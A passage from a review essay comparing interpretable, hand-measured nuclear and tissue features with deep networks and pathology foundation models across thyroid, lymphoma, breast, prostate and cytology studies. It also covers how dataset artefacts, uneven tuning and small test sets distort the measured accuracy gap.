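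Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why such sets should often be large. When outcomes are noisy, complex models fit the noise and do worse on new cases. Analysts then restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. As a practical test, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the same data. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model may do as well.

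Rudin's examples are persuasive for tables of data. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. A list of three rules predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In credit scoring, an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin also uses a broader definition of simple models than many comparisons use. For example, it includes additive models, which sum one curve per feature, so the risk could rise with nuclear area up to a point and then level off. A study that tries only plain logistic regression may overstate the accuracy cost.

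The main objection is that pathology slides are images, not tabular data. In 2018 Rudin claimed that algorithms perform similarly mostly on "structured data with meaningful features", and conceded that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision. The 2025 paper attributes this difference between tabular and image data to noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so image data has little of the noise that makes many models equally good, and complex networks perform best.

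Pathology tasks differ in how noisy they are. Predicting five-year survival is noisy because patients with similar slides can have different outcomes. Detecting obvious invasive cancer in a biopsy is much less noisy. If Rudin is right, interpretable models should lose less accuracy on survival prediction than on cancer detection. But a small accuracy gap on a noisy task would only weakly support this, because errors in the reference diagnosis also shrink the measured gap without changing the real one.

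The argument is also limited to models with the same inputs. It may show that a simple classifier can use a table of nuclear measurements almost as well as a complex classifier can, but it can't show that the table contains everything diagnostically useful on the slide. If the diagnosis depends on the shape of the glands and the program measured only nuclei, no model in the Rashomon set for that table will recover the missing information.

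For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and add up the similarities. Such networks have identified birds about as accurately as the ordinary networks from which they were built. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so a pathologist could see that the network had matched one group of cells to another without knowing whether the match was based on their nuclei, their colour or something else.

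Dziugaite and colleagues treat Rudin's argument as one case among several, the case where simplicity adds little approximation error compared with the estimation error it saves. In their analysis, the accuracy cost can be positive, zero or negative, so researchers have to measure it for each task. Rudin replies that tests on a fixed dataset leave out a benefit of interpretable models. In the power-grid project, reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. The definition above also holds the data fixed, so it leaves out this benefit.

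### A gap of 53 points that says little about cells

Doğan and Yılmaz (2024), in *Histopathology image classification*, report one of the largest gaps between hand-crafted features and deep networks. They used a public collection of colorectal tissue patches, 100,000 for training and 7,180 for testing, in nine classes that include fat, mucus, muscle and tumour. A random forest using hand-crafted features scored 0.44, and a neural network scored 0.97.

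The hand-crafted features were histograms of oriented gradients. The program divides a patch into squares of 10 by 10 pixels and records how strongly brightness changes in each of nine directions. The histograms describe edges at fixed positions and do not measure nuclei. Rotating the patch changes them, although the orientation of tissue on a slide is arbitrary. The network was also an odd choice for the comparison, since it took images of only 28 by 28 pixels. If Doğan and Yılmaz shrank the whole patch to that size, a nucleus 8 micrometres across was two pixels wide, so the network could not have detected its outline either.

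The two scores also seem to measure different things. For each class, Doğan and Yılmaz report how often the network was right about whether a patch belonged to it. These nine accuracies average 0.96, which suggests that the headline 0.97 is such an average. Each mislabelled patch counts as an error for only two of the nine classes, so

average accuracy = 1 − 2e/9,

where e is the share of patches with the wrong label. Random guessing among nine equally common classes would score 0.80. Working backwards, the network labelled about 83% of patches correctly. Without colour correction it labelled only about 31% correctly, compared with the forest's 41%, so the forest may have been ahead. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the forest's scores may come from cross-validation on other patches.

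Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, tested simpler and stronger methods on the same collection.

| Method | Patches labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Gradient histograms, random forest (Doğan and Yılmaz) | 44% |
| Average red, green and blue, random forest | 53.8% |
| Colour histogram of 48 numbers, random forest | 82.2% |
| Small network (Doğan and Yılmaz, recalculated) | about 83% |
| Frozen network trained on photographs, support vector machine | 92.2% |
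| The same network design after fine-tuning | 97.7% |

Three colour averages beat the gradient histograms. In this table, the gap between hand-crafted features and a network ranges from one point to 54, depending on which pair a researcher compares.

The high scores are suspect as well. Ignatov and Malivenko found that most classes have a characteristic colour, that image compression varies between classes, and that most "background" patches are corrupted. *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* (Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that colour correction reduced the colour differences but never removed them. A network can learn these artefacts from the pixels, while a model that uses only nuclear shape mostly can't. Part of any accuracy gap between them on this dataset may therefore have nothing to do with disease.

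A colour-only model is an easy check for this problem. In *Beyond Morphology* (2026), the best colour-only model averaged 60.3% accuracy across several cancer classification tasks, with a spread of 22 points. On tasks where such a model is highly accurate, a network's high score is poor evidence that it recognises cells.

### Other ways a comparison can mislead

Nobody knows the best model of either kind, so a study compares the models it has. Apart from chance,

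measured gap = true cost + shortfall of the interpretable model tested − shortfall of the opaque model tested,

where a shortfall is the distance from the best model of that kind. A weak interpretable model makes the cost look too large, and a weak network makes it look too small. Rudin asks whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by setting a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a deep network from 2018. The reverse also happens. On the colorectal patches, a study that stopped at the frozen network would have missed the 5.5 points that fine-tuning added.

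Unequal tuning has the same effect. If researchers try 50 settings for their own method and use the default settings for the other, the accuracy gap partly reflects the difference in tuning effort. Researchers should try a similar number of settings for both methods.

Choosing features or networks by their test results inflates the score of whichever approach has more options. On 50 test cases, the best of 100 models that guess at random will typically get about 34 right, or 68%. A program that selects from hundreds of cell features can benefit from this luck, and so can a study that tries a dozen networks and reports the best one. Selection should therefore use only the training part of each split, as tuning does in nested cross-validation.

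Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. One of Loddo and colleagues' weighted sums correctly classified more than 99% of the cancerous patches but only 9% of the normal ones, for an accuracy of 44.7%. A cut-off that classified every patch as normal would have given an accuracy of 60.6%. Comparing models by AUC, or by sensitivity at the same specificity, avoids this problem.

### How many cases a fair comparison needs

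When two models read the same cases, those that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the rest. If model A alone is right on b cases and model B alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If two models are equally accurate, McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 6% of cases, and the reverse is true on 4%, so their accuracies differ by two percentage points. With 200 test cases, the expected counts are 12 and 8, and the statistic is (12 − 8)²/(12 + 8) = 0.8, which is no evidence of a difference. With 2,000 cases, the expected counts are 120 and 80, and the statistic is 8, which is above the 3.84 threshold.

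To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 cases.

Detecting a difference between accuracies of 92% and 90% would take about 3,200 patients per group if each model were tested on a separate group. If both models are tested on the same cases and disagree on 10% of them, detecting a five-point difference takes only about 310 cases. With 100 cases, a study can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

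A study that finds "no significant difference" on a small test set has therefore not shown that the interpretable model is as accurate as the deep network. In the 200-case example, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy cost runs from about −2.4 to 6.4 points. With 2,000 cases, it runs from 0.6 to 3.4. The interval is more useful than the significance test result because a reader can see whether it excludes a loss of accuracy large enough to matter to patients.

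DeLong's test for comparing AUCs accounts for the fact that two models tend to perform poorly on the same cases. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.02 and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Wrongly treating the two results as independent would give 0.028. A difference of 0.03 would be significant with a standard error of 0.013 but not with 0.028.

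These sample sizes assume independent cases, but results for patches from the same patient are correlated. The colorectal test set has 7,180 patches from only 50 patients, or about 144 patches each. If the correlation were just 0.1, the set would carry about as much information as 470 independent patches. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole patients at random, with replacement, and recalculating the gap each time (a clustered bootstrap). The spread of these gaps shows how much the result depends on which patients happened to be in the test set.

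## Comparisons on tissue sections

Only a few studies have compared measured features with a deep network on the same tissue sections. In those published before 2025, the measured features scored at least as high as the network, but newer networks have since surpassed the ones tested. Measured features have scored lower than current foundation models, sometimes only slightly.

### Thyroid tumours and papillary-type nuclei

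Böhland and colleagues compared their support vector machine, which uses measured features to detect papillary-type nuclei, with a deep network. The network was ResNet101, a 2016 design pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which they fine-tuned on thyroid images. Their first dataset covers 156 tumours from hospitals in Lübeck and California. A pathologist selected the images, usually ten per tumour, from tumour areas.

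| Tumour | Papillary-type nuclei | Measured features right | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follicular carcinoma | no | 26 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Follicular adenoma | no | 52 of 53 | 49 of 53 |
| NIFTP | yes | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Follicular variant of papillary carcinoma | yes | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Classical papillary carcinoma | yes | 48 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| All | | 140 of 156 (89.7%) | 139 of 156 (89.1%) |

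For detecting papillary-type nuclei, the measured features had a sensitivity of 87% (62/71) and a specificity of 92% (78/85). The network had a sensitivity of 89% (63/71) and a specificity of 89% (76/85). These figures do not measure how well either method detects cancer. Follicular carcinoma is malignant but counts as negative because it lacks these nuclei. NIFTP has them, so it counts as positive, even though doctors removed "carcinoma" from its name to spare patients overtreatment.

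The two methods' results differ by one patient, possibly because of how ties were counted. The network classified each image separately, and the majority result determined the patient's classification. When ten images split five to five, Böhland and colleagues counted the patient as an error. The method based on measured features could not produce a tie, because it pooled the nuclei from all of a patient's images before classifying.

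The tuning was also uneven. Böhland and colleagues could choose among up to 1,224 combinations of preprocessing, feature selection and classifier for the measured features, but only 15 combinations of network and image augmentation (random changes to the training images). A support vector machine scored 85.9% with default settings and all 72 features, and 84.0% with the settings that had worked best on their other collection. Without a search on this collection, the measured features would therefore have trailed the network by three to five points.

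The tumours in the second collection are harder to classify. Six institutions had submitted them as possible cases of one variant of papillary carcinoma, so even those without papillary-type nuclei had looked suspicious. A panel of 24 thyroid pathologists labelled 133 tumours by majority view, 103 with papillary-type nuclei and 30 without. The measured features classified 83.5% of the tumours correctly, and the network classified 77.4% correctly, the same as labelling every tumour "papillary-type".

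The network did better than such a program, though, with a kappa of 0.35 instead of 0. If the published accuracies and kappas describe the pooled test cases, only one set of whole numbers fits them:

| | Right on the 103 with papillary-type nuclei | Right on the 30 without | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured features | 97 (94%) | 14 (47%) | 70% |
| Network | 88 (85%) | 15 (50%) | 68% |
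| Always "papillary-type" | 103 (100%) | 0 | 50% |

Both methods recognised only about half of the tumours without these nuclei, and the measured features' lead came entirely from the larger class. By McNemar's test, a lead of eight patients is significant only if one method was right and the other wrong for at most 16 patients.

Böhland and colleagues conclude that both methods can reach the level of an expert pathologist. On an average tumour, 71.2% of the panel voted with the majority, and both methods beat that figure. But giving the same answer for every tumour beats it too, so the comparison provides little evidence of skill. On the 27 tumours where at least 80% of the panel agreed, the method using measured features was right every time, the network was right on 26, and the constant answer was right on 25.

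### Lymphoma in eight groups

Shankar and colleagues sorted 602 lymphomas from one cancer centre in Guatemala into eight groups that call for different treatment. They used small cores of H&E-stained tissue from areas that blood-cancer pathologists had selected. They expected measured features to do better than deep networks because some groups had so few cases. They compared boosted trees trained on these features with two deep networks fine-tuned on the lymphoma images. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on unlabelled pathology slides, and TripletNet on breast cancer slides.

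The best model with measured features reached 64.3% accuracy (95% interval 55.7% to 72.9%), compared with 53.5% (44.8% to 62.2%) for the ResNet and 52.8% for TripletNet. Always choosing the most common group would score about 45%. The percentages fit a test set of 129 cases, so the lead over the ResNet is 14 patients. Shankar and colleagues give an interval of 0.3 to 24.6 points for the lead over TripletNet, so the difference could be almost nothing or very large.

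The size of the lead also partly reflects choosing the model with the highest test accuracy from 12 feature sets, when only two networks were tested. The chosen set includes the coordinates of nuclei and cells within the image, which should have no bearing on the diagnosis. Nuclear size and shape alone reached 59.7%, six points above the better network.

The results for each group, given as F1 scores, are less favourable to either method.

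| Lymphoma group | Training cases | Measured features | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse large B-cell | 188 | 78.7% | 72.5% |
| Classic Hodgkin | 67 | 74.5% | 59.7% |
| Mantle cell | 42 | 71.0% | 51.1% |
| Follicular | 35 | 31.6% | 27.7% |
| Natural killer T-cell | 31 | 25.0% | 34.1% |
| Mature T-cell | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal zone | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aggressive B-cell | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the three smallest groups, neither method identified any cases correctly. The test set must have held only a few cases of each, so these results may partly be due to chance, but a hospital could not rely on either program for these diagnoses. Four pathologists who saw only H&E-stained tissue also struggled, with overall accuracies between 56.1% and 63.5%.

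In practice, pathologists diagnose lymphoma using antibody stains as well as H&E. These stains mark particular proteins and show, for instance, whether a lymphoma arose from B cells or T cells. Shankar and colleagues merged the eight groups into five and gave their model a pathologist's readings of six such stains. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 85.3%, and the F1 score for T-cell lymphomas rose from 17% to 92%. That gain is larger than the gap between measured features and networks, so for this disease, choosing the right stains may matter more than choosing between the two kinds of model.

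### Breast cancer subtypes from 12 nuclear features

Barman and colleagues used the same L1-regularized logistic regression on several sets of features, which makes theirs the most evenly matched of the comparisons with an older network. They predicted the subtype of breast tumours from 556 patients. The subtype depends on three proteins, HER2 and two hormone receptors, which laboratories test for separately. Tumours without any of the three are called triple-negative.

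The learned features came from a pretrained ResNet50, which produced 2,048 numbers. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed them to 512. Scores are AUCs.

| Subtype | Patients | 12 nuclear features, PathAI outlines | 12 nuclear features, HoVer-Net outlines | 607 measured features | 512 learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive | 83 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hormone receptor-positive | 370 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
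| Triple-negative | 103 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

With 83 HER2-positive patients, each AUC in the first row has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the difference between the methods. The 12 features have a sizeable lead only for triple-negative tumours, and that lead of 0.08 disappears when HoVer-Net traces the nuclei instead of PathAI's software. Otherwise, the 12 features matched the learned ones.

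The 512 learned features were a modest baseline, because Barman and colleagues did not fine-tune the network for this task or test a pathology foundation model. Still, it is remarkable that 12 simple features predict these subtypes at all, since nobody defines the subtypes by how the nuclei look. The likely reason is that HER2-positive and triple-negative tumours tend to have large, variable nuclei, while hormone receptor-positive tumours have more uniform ones.

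Barman and colleagues also applied the 12-feature models unchanged to two outside groups of patients. In a group of 89, the AUCs were 0.82 for HER2-positive, 0.72 for hormone receptor-positive and 0.70 for triple-negative tumours. In a group of 49 who had already received drug treatment, the AUCs were 0.77, 0.69 and 0.64. The paper reports no scores for the learned features in either group, so these results test the measured features but don't compare them with a network. Both groups are also small, and the 0.64 rests on 12 triple-negative tumours and is compatible with guessing.

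### Altered stroma in prostate cancer

Measured features are most clearly less accurate than deep networks on tissue that contains no tumour cells. *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* is about the supporting tissue of the prostate, which can change near a cancer. The researchers cut slides from whole removed prostates into squares 256 pixels (about 64 micrometres) wide and discarded every square that contained gland or tumour cells. The network was the foundation model UNI with frozen weights, followed by two small trainable layers.

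For the interpretable models, the researchers measured the size, shape and texture of the nuclei and the contrast just around them, along with 29 features of the collagen fibres, such as length and alignment. Because H&E shows collagen poorly, a separate network first generated an image of the fibres. The researchers then tried a random forest, boosted trees, naive Bayes and a small neural network on the measurements. On 64 patients kept for testing, the best of these reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.85 for UNI.

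Both approaches used flexible classifiers and the same patient split, so the simplicity of the classifier can't explain the gap of 0.12. Most of the gap presumably reflects information that the measurements left out. A strictly interpretable model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, might have scored even lower.

The measurements were still related to the network's labels. Squares labelled reactive had larger nuclei than other squares from the same patient, and more collagen in shorter, less orderly fibres. But a square 64 micrometres wide contains few nuclei, so one badly outlined nucleus can distort its averages, whereas each patient's averages in the thyroid study covered thousands of nuclei.

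The main weakness is the labels, which the researchers assigned by location rather than having a pathologist mark the altered stroma. They labelled stroma within the tumour area as reactive, and stroma at least 10 millimetres from any tumour as normal. They took the normal examples only from patients with low-grade cancer, so a network could gain some accuracy from any feature that distinguishes those patients' slides. The AUC of 0.85 therefore measures how well the network classifies stroma by where it came from, which may or may not matter to a patient.

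Four pathologists tried the same task on 100 squares, half of each kind. The most accurate pathologist classified 59% correctly, compared with 70% for the network, and the pathologists barely agreed with one another (kappas of 0.01 to 0.28). Thyroid pathologists have a list of nuclear criteria that a programmer can turn into features, but there seems to be no such list for reactive stroma that works on H&E, so the researchers had to guess what to measure.

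### Current foundation models on breast tissue

*What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* compares measured features with many networks on nearly the same patients. The models predict four gene programmes (groups of genes whose activity indicates a trait of the tumour), so the paper tests what information they can extract from a slide, not how well they diagnose. For 284 patients with breast cancer, a regression model predicted each programme from 54 cell-count features, from tissue composition (the shares of carcinoma, stroma and necrosis) or from the networks' averaged patch embeddings.

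The scores are rank correlations between predicted and measured activity. The general-image column shows the best score from three DINOv2 networks for each programme, in tests that included one additional patient.

| Gene programme | Tissue composition | 54 cell features | General-image network | UNI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.487 |
| Proliferation | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.331 | 0.513 |
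| Basal | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| Immune | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.480 | 0.561 |

The cell features scored higher than the general-image networks on all four programmes. Of the 11 networks, only UNI2 scored higher than the cell features on all four. Its predecessor, UNI, scored slightly lower than the cell features on the immune programme. UNI2's advantage may be a little inflated, because it was chosen as the best network based on results from the same patients.

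The gap is widest for proliferation. Counting cell types may give little information about how fast the cells divide, whereas a network can also use the appearance of the nuclei. The gap is narrowest for the immune programme, where counting immune cells comes close to measuring the trait itself. For the basal programme, cell composition alone came within 0.024 of UNI2, a difference well within chance. The composition model is also the most readable, because a pathologist could check the proportions by eye.

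Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, studied the distinction between usual and atypical ductal hyperplasia. The usual form is a harmless overgrowth of cells in the milk ducts and needs only follow-up, while the atypical form often leads to surgery. The two differ mainly in the appearance of the cells, so measured features should work well here. On lesions that experts had outlined in BRACS, a public collection of 547 breast slides, features of the nuclei and their arrangement separated the two diagnoses with an AUC of 0.77 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.84).

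Adding those measurements to a foundation model's embedding of the same lesion brought no improvement. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the embedding already contains the cell-level information in the measurements. This is a stronger finding than a higher score for the network would be, because it suggests that the measurements contain nothing useful that the network lacks. The finding applies only to one set of measurements and one boundary.

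Other results from Hernandez and colleagues show how easily a study can underestimate a foundation model. The usual approach trains on whole slides, and in BRACS a slide's label names only its most severe lesion. Only 39% of the slides with outlined atypical hyperplasia carry that label, so the network sees most of the atypical tissue under a different label. Slide-level models based on four current foundation models reached F1 scores of only 0.15 to 0.23 for atypical hyperplasia. When Hernandez and colleagues instead used the same embeddings to train a separate classifier for each diagnostic boundary on the outlined lesions, AUCs were 0.06 to 0.29 higher than those of the slide model given the same lesions. Comparing measured features with the slide-level model would therefore have made the embeddings look less informative than they are, because of how the slides were labeled.

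### Results without a matched opponent

CAMELYON16, a contest held in 2016, asked teams to find breast cancer metastases in slides of lymph nodes. Some entries used hand-crafted features, but deep networks took the leading places, and the result helped to turn the field towards them. Each team chose its own features, classifier and amount of effort, so the contest was not a matched comparison. The task also suited networks, because the organisers supplied outlines of the metastases in the training slides, and each slide therefore yielded a great many labelled patches. TripletNet, one of the losing networks in the lymphoma study, had been trained on this collection.

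Measured features have scored highly in melanoma, but the accuracy cost can't be calculated from that score. *From Slide to Insight* (Venturi, Veronesi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program by Veronesi's group that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. A neural network traces more than six million nuclei, and the program computes 44 measurements of their shape and spacing. It then classifies using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measurements that best separates the two groups.

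The program reached an accuracy of 90.4% and a sensitivity of 84.4%, and 86.5% of its melanoma calls were correct. If all three figures describe the same cases, about a third were melanomas, the specificity was about 93%, and calling every case a mole would have given an accuracy of 67%. The strongest features included irregular spacing and variation in nuclear size and shape, which pathologists also look for.

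Venturi and colleagues report accuracies of 85% to 96% for deep networks across 18 melanoma studies, and 90.4% falls in the middle of that range. Those networks were tested on different slides, with different proportions of melanoma and perhaps easier moles, so a network trained on the slides behind the 90.4% result might have scored 88% or 97%.

### Why the results differ

Böhland and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues both suspect that their networks had too few training cases. In the harder thyroid collection, the network learned from only 79 tumours at a time. But the prostate network learned from just 169 patients and still scored well above the measured features. The difference may be how much each network had to learn from the labels. Shankar and colleagues adjusted every layer of their networks, whereas the prostate researchers left UNI's weights unchanged and trained only two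 small layers. Each prostate slide also supplied many labelled squares.

The lymphoma groups don't fit the explanation that measured features do better simply because they need fewer training cases either. If that were the reason, their lead should grow as the groups get smaller, but it is largest for the groups with 67 and 42 training cases, reverses at 31 and is zero below that. Measured features may have an advantage only above some minimum number of cases, but none of the studies tested this by varying the number of training cases.

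The diseases themselves are another good explanation for the high scores of measured features. In the thyroid study, the label was a judgement about nuclei, so a program that measured nuclei was measuring what defined the right answer. Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, the group that measured features recognised best, consists by definition of large cells, with nuclei at least twice the size of a normal lymphocyte's. These results do not show that measured features would beat a good network on such diseases. The two breast hyperplasias also differ mainly in their cells, and there the measurements added nothing to the embedding.

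Conversely, features measured from single nuclei should do badly when the diagnosis depends on something outside the nucleus. Atypical ductal hyperplasia and low-grade carcinoma in situ have the same cells in the same arrangement, and pathologists separate them by extent, with the cutoff at about 2 millimetres or two duct spaces. A single nucleus can't show that extent, but a program could measure it across the tissue, just as it can measure the tissue proportions that nearly matched UNI2 on the basal programme. The prostate researchers also measured something outside the nucleus, the collagen, and still fell 0.12 short. Accuracy seems to depend on whether anyone knows what to measure, wherever in the tissue it lies.

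The programs in both older studies also did not have to find the tumour, because pathologists had already chosen the tissue. On a whole slide, the search can be much of the problem. In BRACS, the atypical lesion that determined the label covered a median of 0.17% of the slide, so it would barely change averages over all the nuclei.

The strength of the deep network used for comparison fits the results better than any of these explanations. Measured features matched or beat a fine-tuned ResNet-101, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a compressed set of ResNet-50 features, but scored lower than UNI and UNI2. Because the tasks also differed, most of these studies can't separate the effect of the network from that of the task. Only the gene-programme study compared different networks on the same task, and changing the network reversed the result on all four programmes. Running a current foundation model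 on the thyroid and lymphoma images would show how much of the measured features' earlier advantage remains.

### The paired results

Each gap is the network's score minus the measured features' score, so a negative gap means the measured features scored higher. Averaging the gaps would be meaningless because accuracy, AUC and rank correlation are measured on different scales.

| Task and source | Cases scored | Network | Measured features | Network's score | Gap |
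|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillary-type thyroid nuclei, Böhland and colleagues | 156 | ResNet101 | 89.7% | 89.1% | −0.6 points |
| The same, borderline tumours | 133 | ResNet101 | 83.5% | 77.4% | −6 points |
| Eight lymphoma groups, Shankar and colleagues | about 129 | ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 53.5% | −11 points |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, Barman and colleagues | 556 | ResNet50, compressed | AUC 0.73 | AUC 0.70 | −0.03 |
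| Hormone receptor-positive breast cancer | 556 | ResNet50, compressed | AUC 0.79 to 0.80 | AUC 0.77 | −0.02 to −0.03 |
| Triple-negative breast cancer | 556 | ResNet50, compressed | AUC 0.75 to 0.83 | AUC 0.75 | 0 to −0.08 |
| Reactive stroma, *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* | 64 | UNI | AUC 0.728 | AUC 0.85 | +0.12 |
| Four gene programmes, *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* | 284 | UNI2 | correlation 0.43 to 0.52 | correlation 0.49 to 0.56 | +0.04 to +0.09 |

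## Comparisons on single cells

Deep networks have scored higher than measured features in most comparisons on single cells. Loose cells ought to favour measured features, because a program can trace the whole cell and pathologists already judge it by its nucleus and cytoplasm. On cervical cells, networks led by about 1.5 to 4 percentage points, and the one comparison that favoured measured features used an old network and few cells.

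### Why loose cells suit measurement

A cell that touches no other has a visible border all the way round, so a program can measure its cytoplasm instead of estimating it by expanding the nucleus outline. The nucleus-to-cell ratio then describes the actual cell. Even a simple method may be enough to outline such a cell. In *Stochastic Feature Selection and Machine Learning for Optimized Cervical Cancer Classification*, Jeleń, Stankiewicz-Antosz and colleagues (2025) outlined cervical cells by sorting the pixels of each image by colour into nucleus, cytoplasm and background, a method that would mostly fail in H&E-stained tissue.

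An accurate ratio still isn't enough for a diagnosis, because the ratio varies so much between types of normal cell. According to *A pap-smear analysis tool (PAT) for detection of cervical cancer*, it averages 0.01 in superficial squamous cells and 0.03 in intermediate ones, but 0.35 in columnar cells, which line the canal of the cervix. Mildly abnormal squamous cells average 4,690 pixels of nucleus and 15,459 pixels of cytoplasm, a ratio of about 0.23. A cut-off low enough to detect them would also flag most normal columnar cells.

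Cells on real smears often overlap, and public collections avoid this difficulty by having people crop out single cells in advance. *On the importance of nucleus features in the classification of cervical cells* (Plissiti and Nikou, 2012) used the nucleus alone because programs could not yet outline the cytoplasm reliably.

### Breast aspirates in the Wisconsin dataset

The best-known collection of cell measurements, the Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer dataset, covers needle samples from 569 breast lumps, 212 malignant and 357 benign. An operator drew a rough outline around each chosen nucleus on a screen, and a program adjusted it to fit the visible edge. The program then measured ten properties of each nucleus: radius, perimeter, area, texture (the spread of its grey values), smoothness, compactness, concavity, number of concave points, symmetry and fractal dimension (how ragged the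 outline is). The dataset has 30 features because it gives three values for each property: the mean over the sample's nuclei, the standard error, and a "worst" value, the mean of the three largest.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, trained seven kinds of classifier on these features with nested cross-validation. A linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of the features, reached an AUC of 0.994. A more flexible support vector machine reached 0.995, boosted trees 0.991 and a random forest 0.989. Using a simple classifier therefore sacrificed almost no performance on these measurements. The dataset contains no images on which to run a network, so the performance lost by using measured features instead of images cannot be determined from it.

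With cut-offs chosen on the training cases, the linear model detected 204 of the 212 cancers (a sensitivity of 96.2%) and correctly classified 354 of the 357 benign lumps (a specificity of 99.2%). With lower cut-offs, it detected six more cancers but produced 45 more false positives.

The same team also tested how few features a logistic regression needed, ranking them on the training cases only.

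| Features | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.975 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 0.989 | 93.9% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 0.996 | 95.8% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| 30 | 0.994 | 95.8% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

A model with three features is easy to work through by hand, and its AUC is only 0.019 lower than the full model's. But its lower accuracy means about 31 more wrong diagnoses among 569 patients. When AUC is close to 1, a small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in errors.

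The linear model's weights also give an example of the misreading that Lipton warns about. Malignant samples vary more in compactness than benign ones, yet the weight on that variation was negative in all five rounds of cross-validation. This is because several other features measure nearly the same thing, and the model uses this one to correct for them. A pathologist who read the weight on its own would wrongly conclude that more variation in compactness suggests a benign sample.

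Near-perfect scores on this dataset are weak evidence about routine work. Because of the operator's work, the program did not have to find nuclei or separate those that touch, and errors in these steps would especially affect the "worst" features. The worst radius averages 13.4 in benign samples and 21.1 in malignant ones. If an automatic program merged three pairs of benign nuclei of that size, each pair would have twice the area of a single nucleus and a radius of about 18.9, well within the malignant range. The merged pairs would be the three largest objects, so they alone would determine the "worst" value.

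The choice of nuclei matters for a similar reason, since an operator who picks the most abnormal-looking ones raises the values of the same features. Li, Zhang and colleagues add that the samples come from a single source and do not cover variation in preparation, staining or scanning. Every sample is also labelled benign or malignant, while a working laboratory receives many that its cytologists can't classify as either.

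### Bile duct brushings with the doubtful cases left in

A study of bile duct brushings shows how doubtful cases can affect a model's score. Doctors collect these cells by passing a brush through a narrowed duct, and inflammation or an earlier stent often makes benign cells look suspicious. In *Automated analysis of computerized morphological features of cell clusters associated with malignancy*, Monabbati, Leo and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 58 patients whose cytology had been clearly benign or malignant. Because the cells lay in clusters, the researchers used a watershed algorithm to separate the nuclei. They selected five measurements of nuclear shape and five of texture from a set of 536, and combined the ten using linear discriminant analysis.

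On the training patients, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.87. On 66 other patients, including 15 whom cytologists had called "atypical", the AUC was 0.79. Other differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop. For example, a pathologist chose the training clusters, while a program chose most of the test clusters.

At the cut-off that Monabbati and colleagues adopted, the program detected 25 of the 37 cancers (68%) and correctly classified 27 of the 29 benign cases (93%) as benign. They compare this with a sensitivity of 46% for the cytologists, who called 17 of the 37 cancers malignant, but they count every "atypical" reading as a missed cancer. Because 14 of the 15 patients with atypical readings did have cancer, a hospital that treated "atypical" as a warning would have caught 31 of the 37 cancers (84%) with one false alarm, compared with the program's two.

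Among the atypical patients, the program flagged ten of the 14 cancers, which could help an undecided cytologist. The paper's 100% specificity for this group is based on one benign patient. Monabbati and colleagues did not run a deep network because they judged the training set too small, so the difference in accuracy between the two approaches is unknown here.

### Cervical cells read both ways

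Most of the paired evidence comes from cervical smears. The cleanest case is SIPaKMeD, a collection of 4,049 cells from Greece, because Plissiti, Dimitrakopoulos and colleagues, in *SIPAKMED*, ran both methods on the same training and test cells. They cropped the cells by hand from 966 images, and experts outlined every nucleus and cytoplasm. Both methods sorted the cells into five types. For the first, the researchers measured the same 26 features of brightness, texture and shape in the nucleus and in the cytoplasm. The network, a version of the VGG-19 design, received the cropped image shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels.

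| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 nucleus features | Support vector machine | 83.5% |
| 26 cytoplasm features | Support vector machine | 91.7% |
| Features taken from the trained network | Support vector machine | 94.4% |
| Pixels | The network itself | 95.4% |

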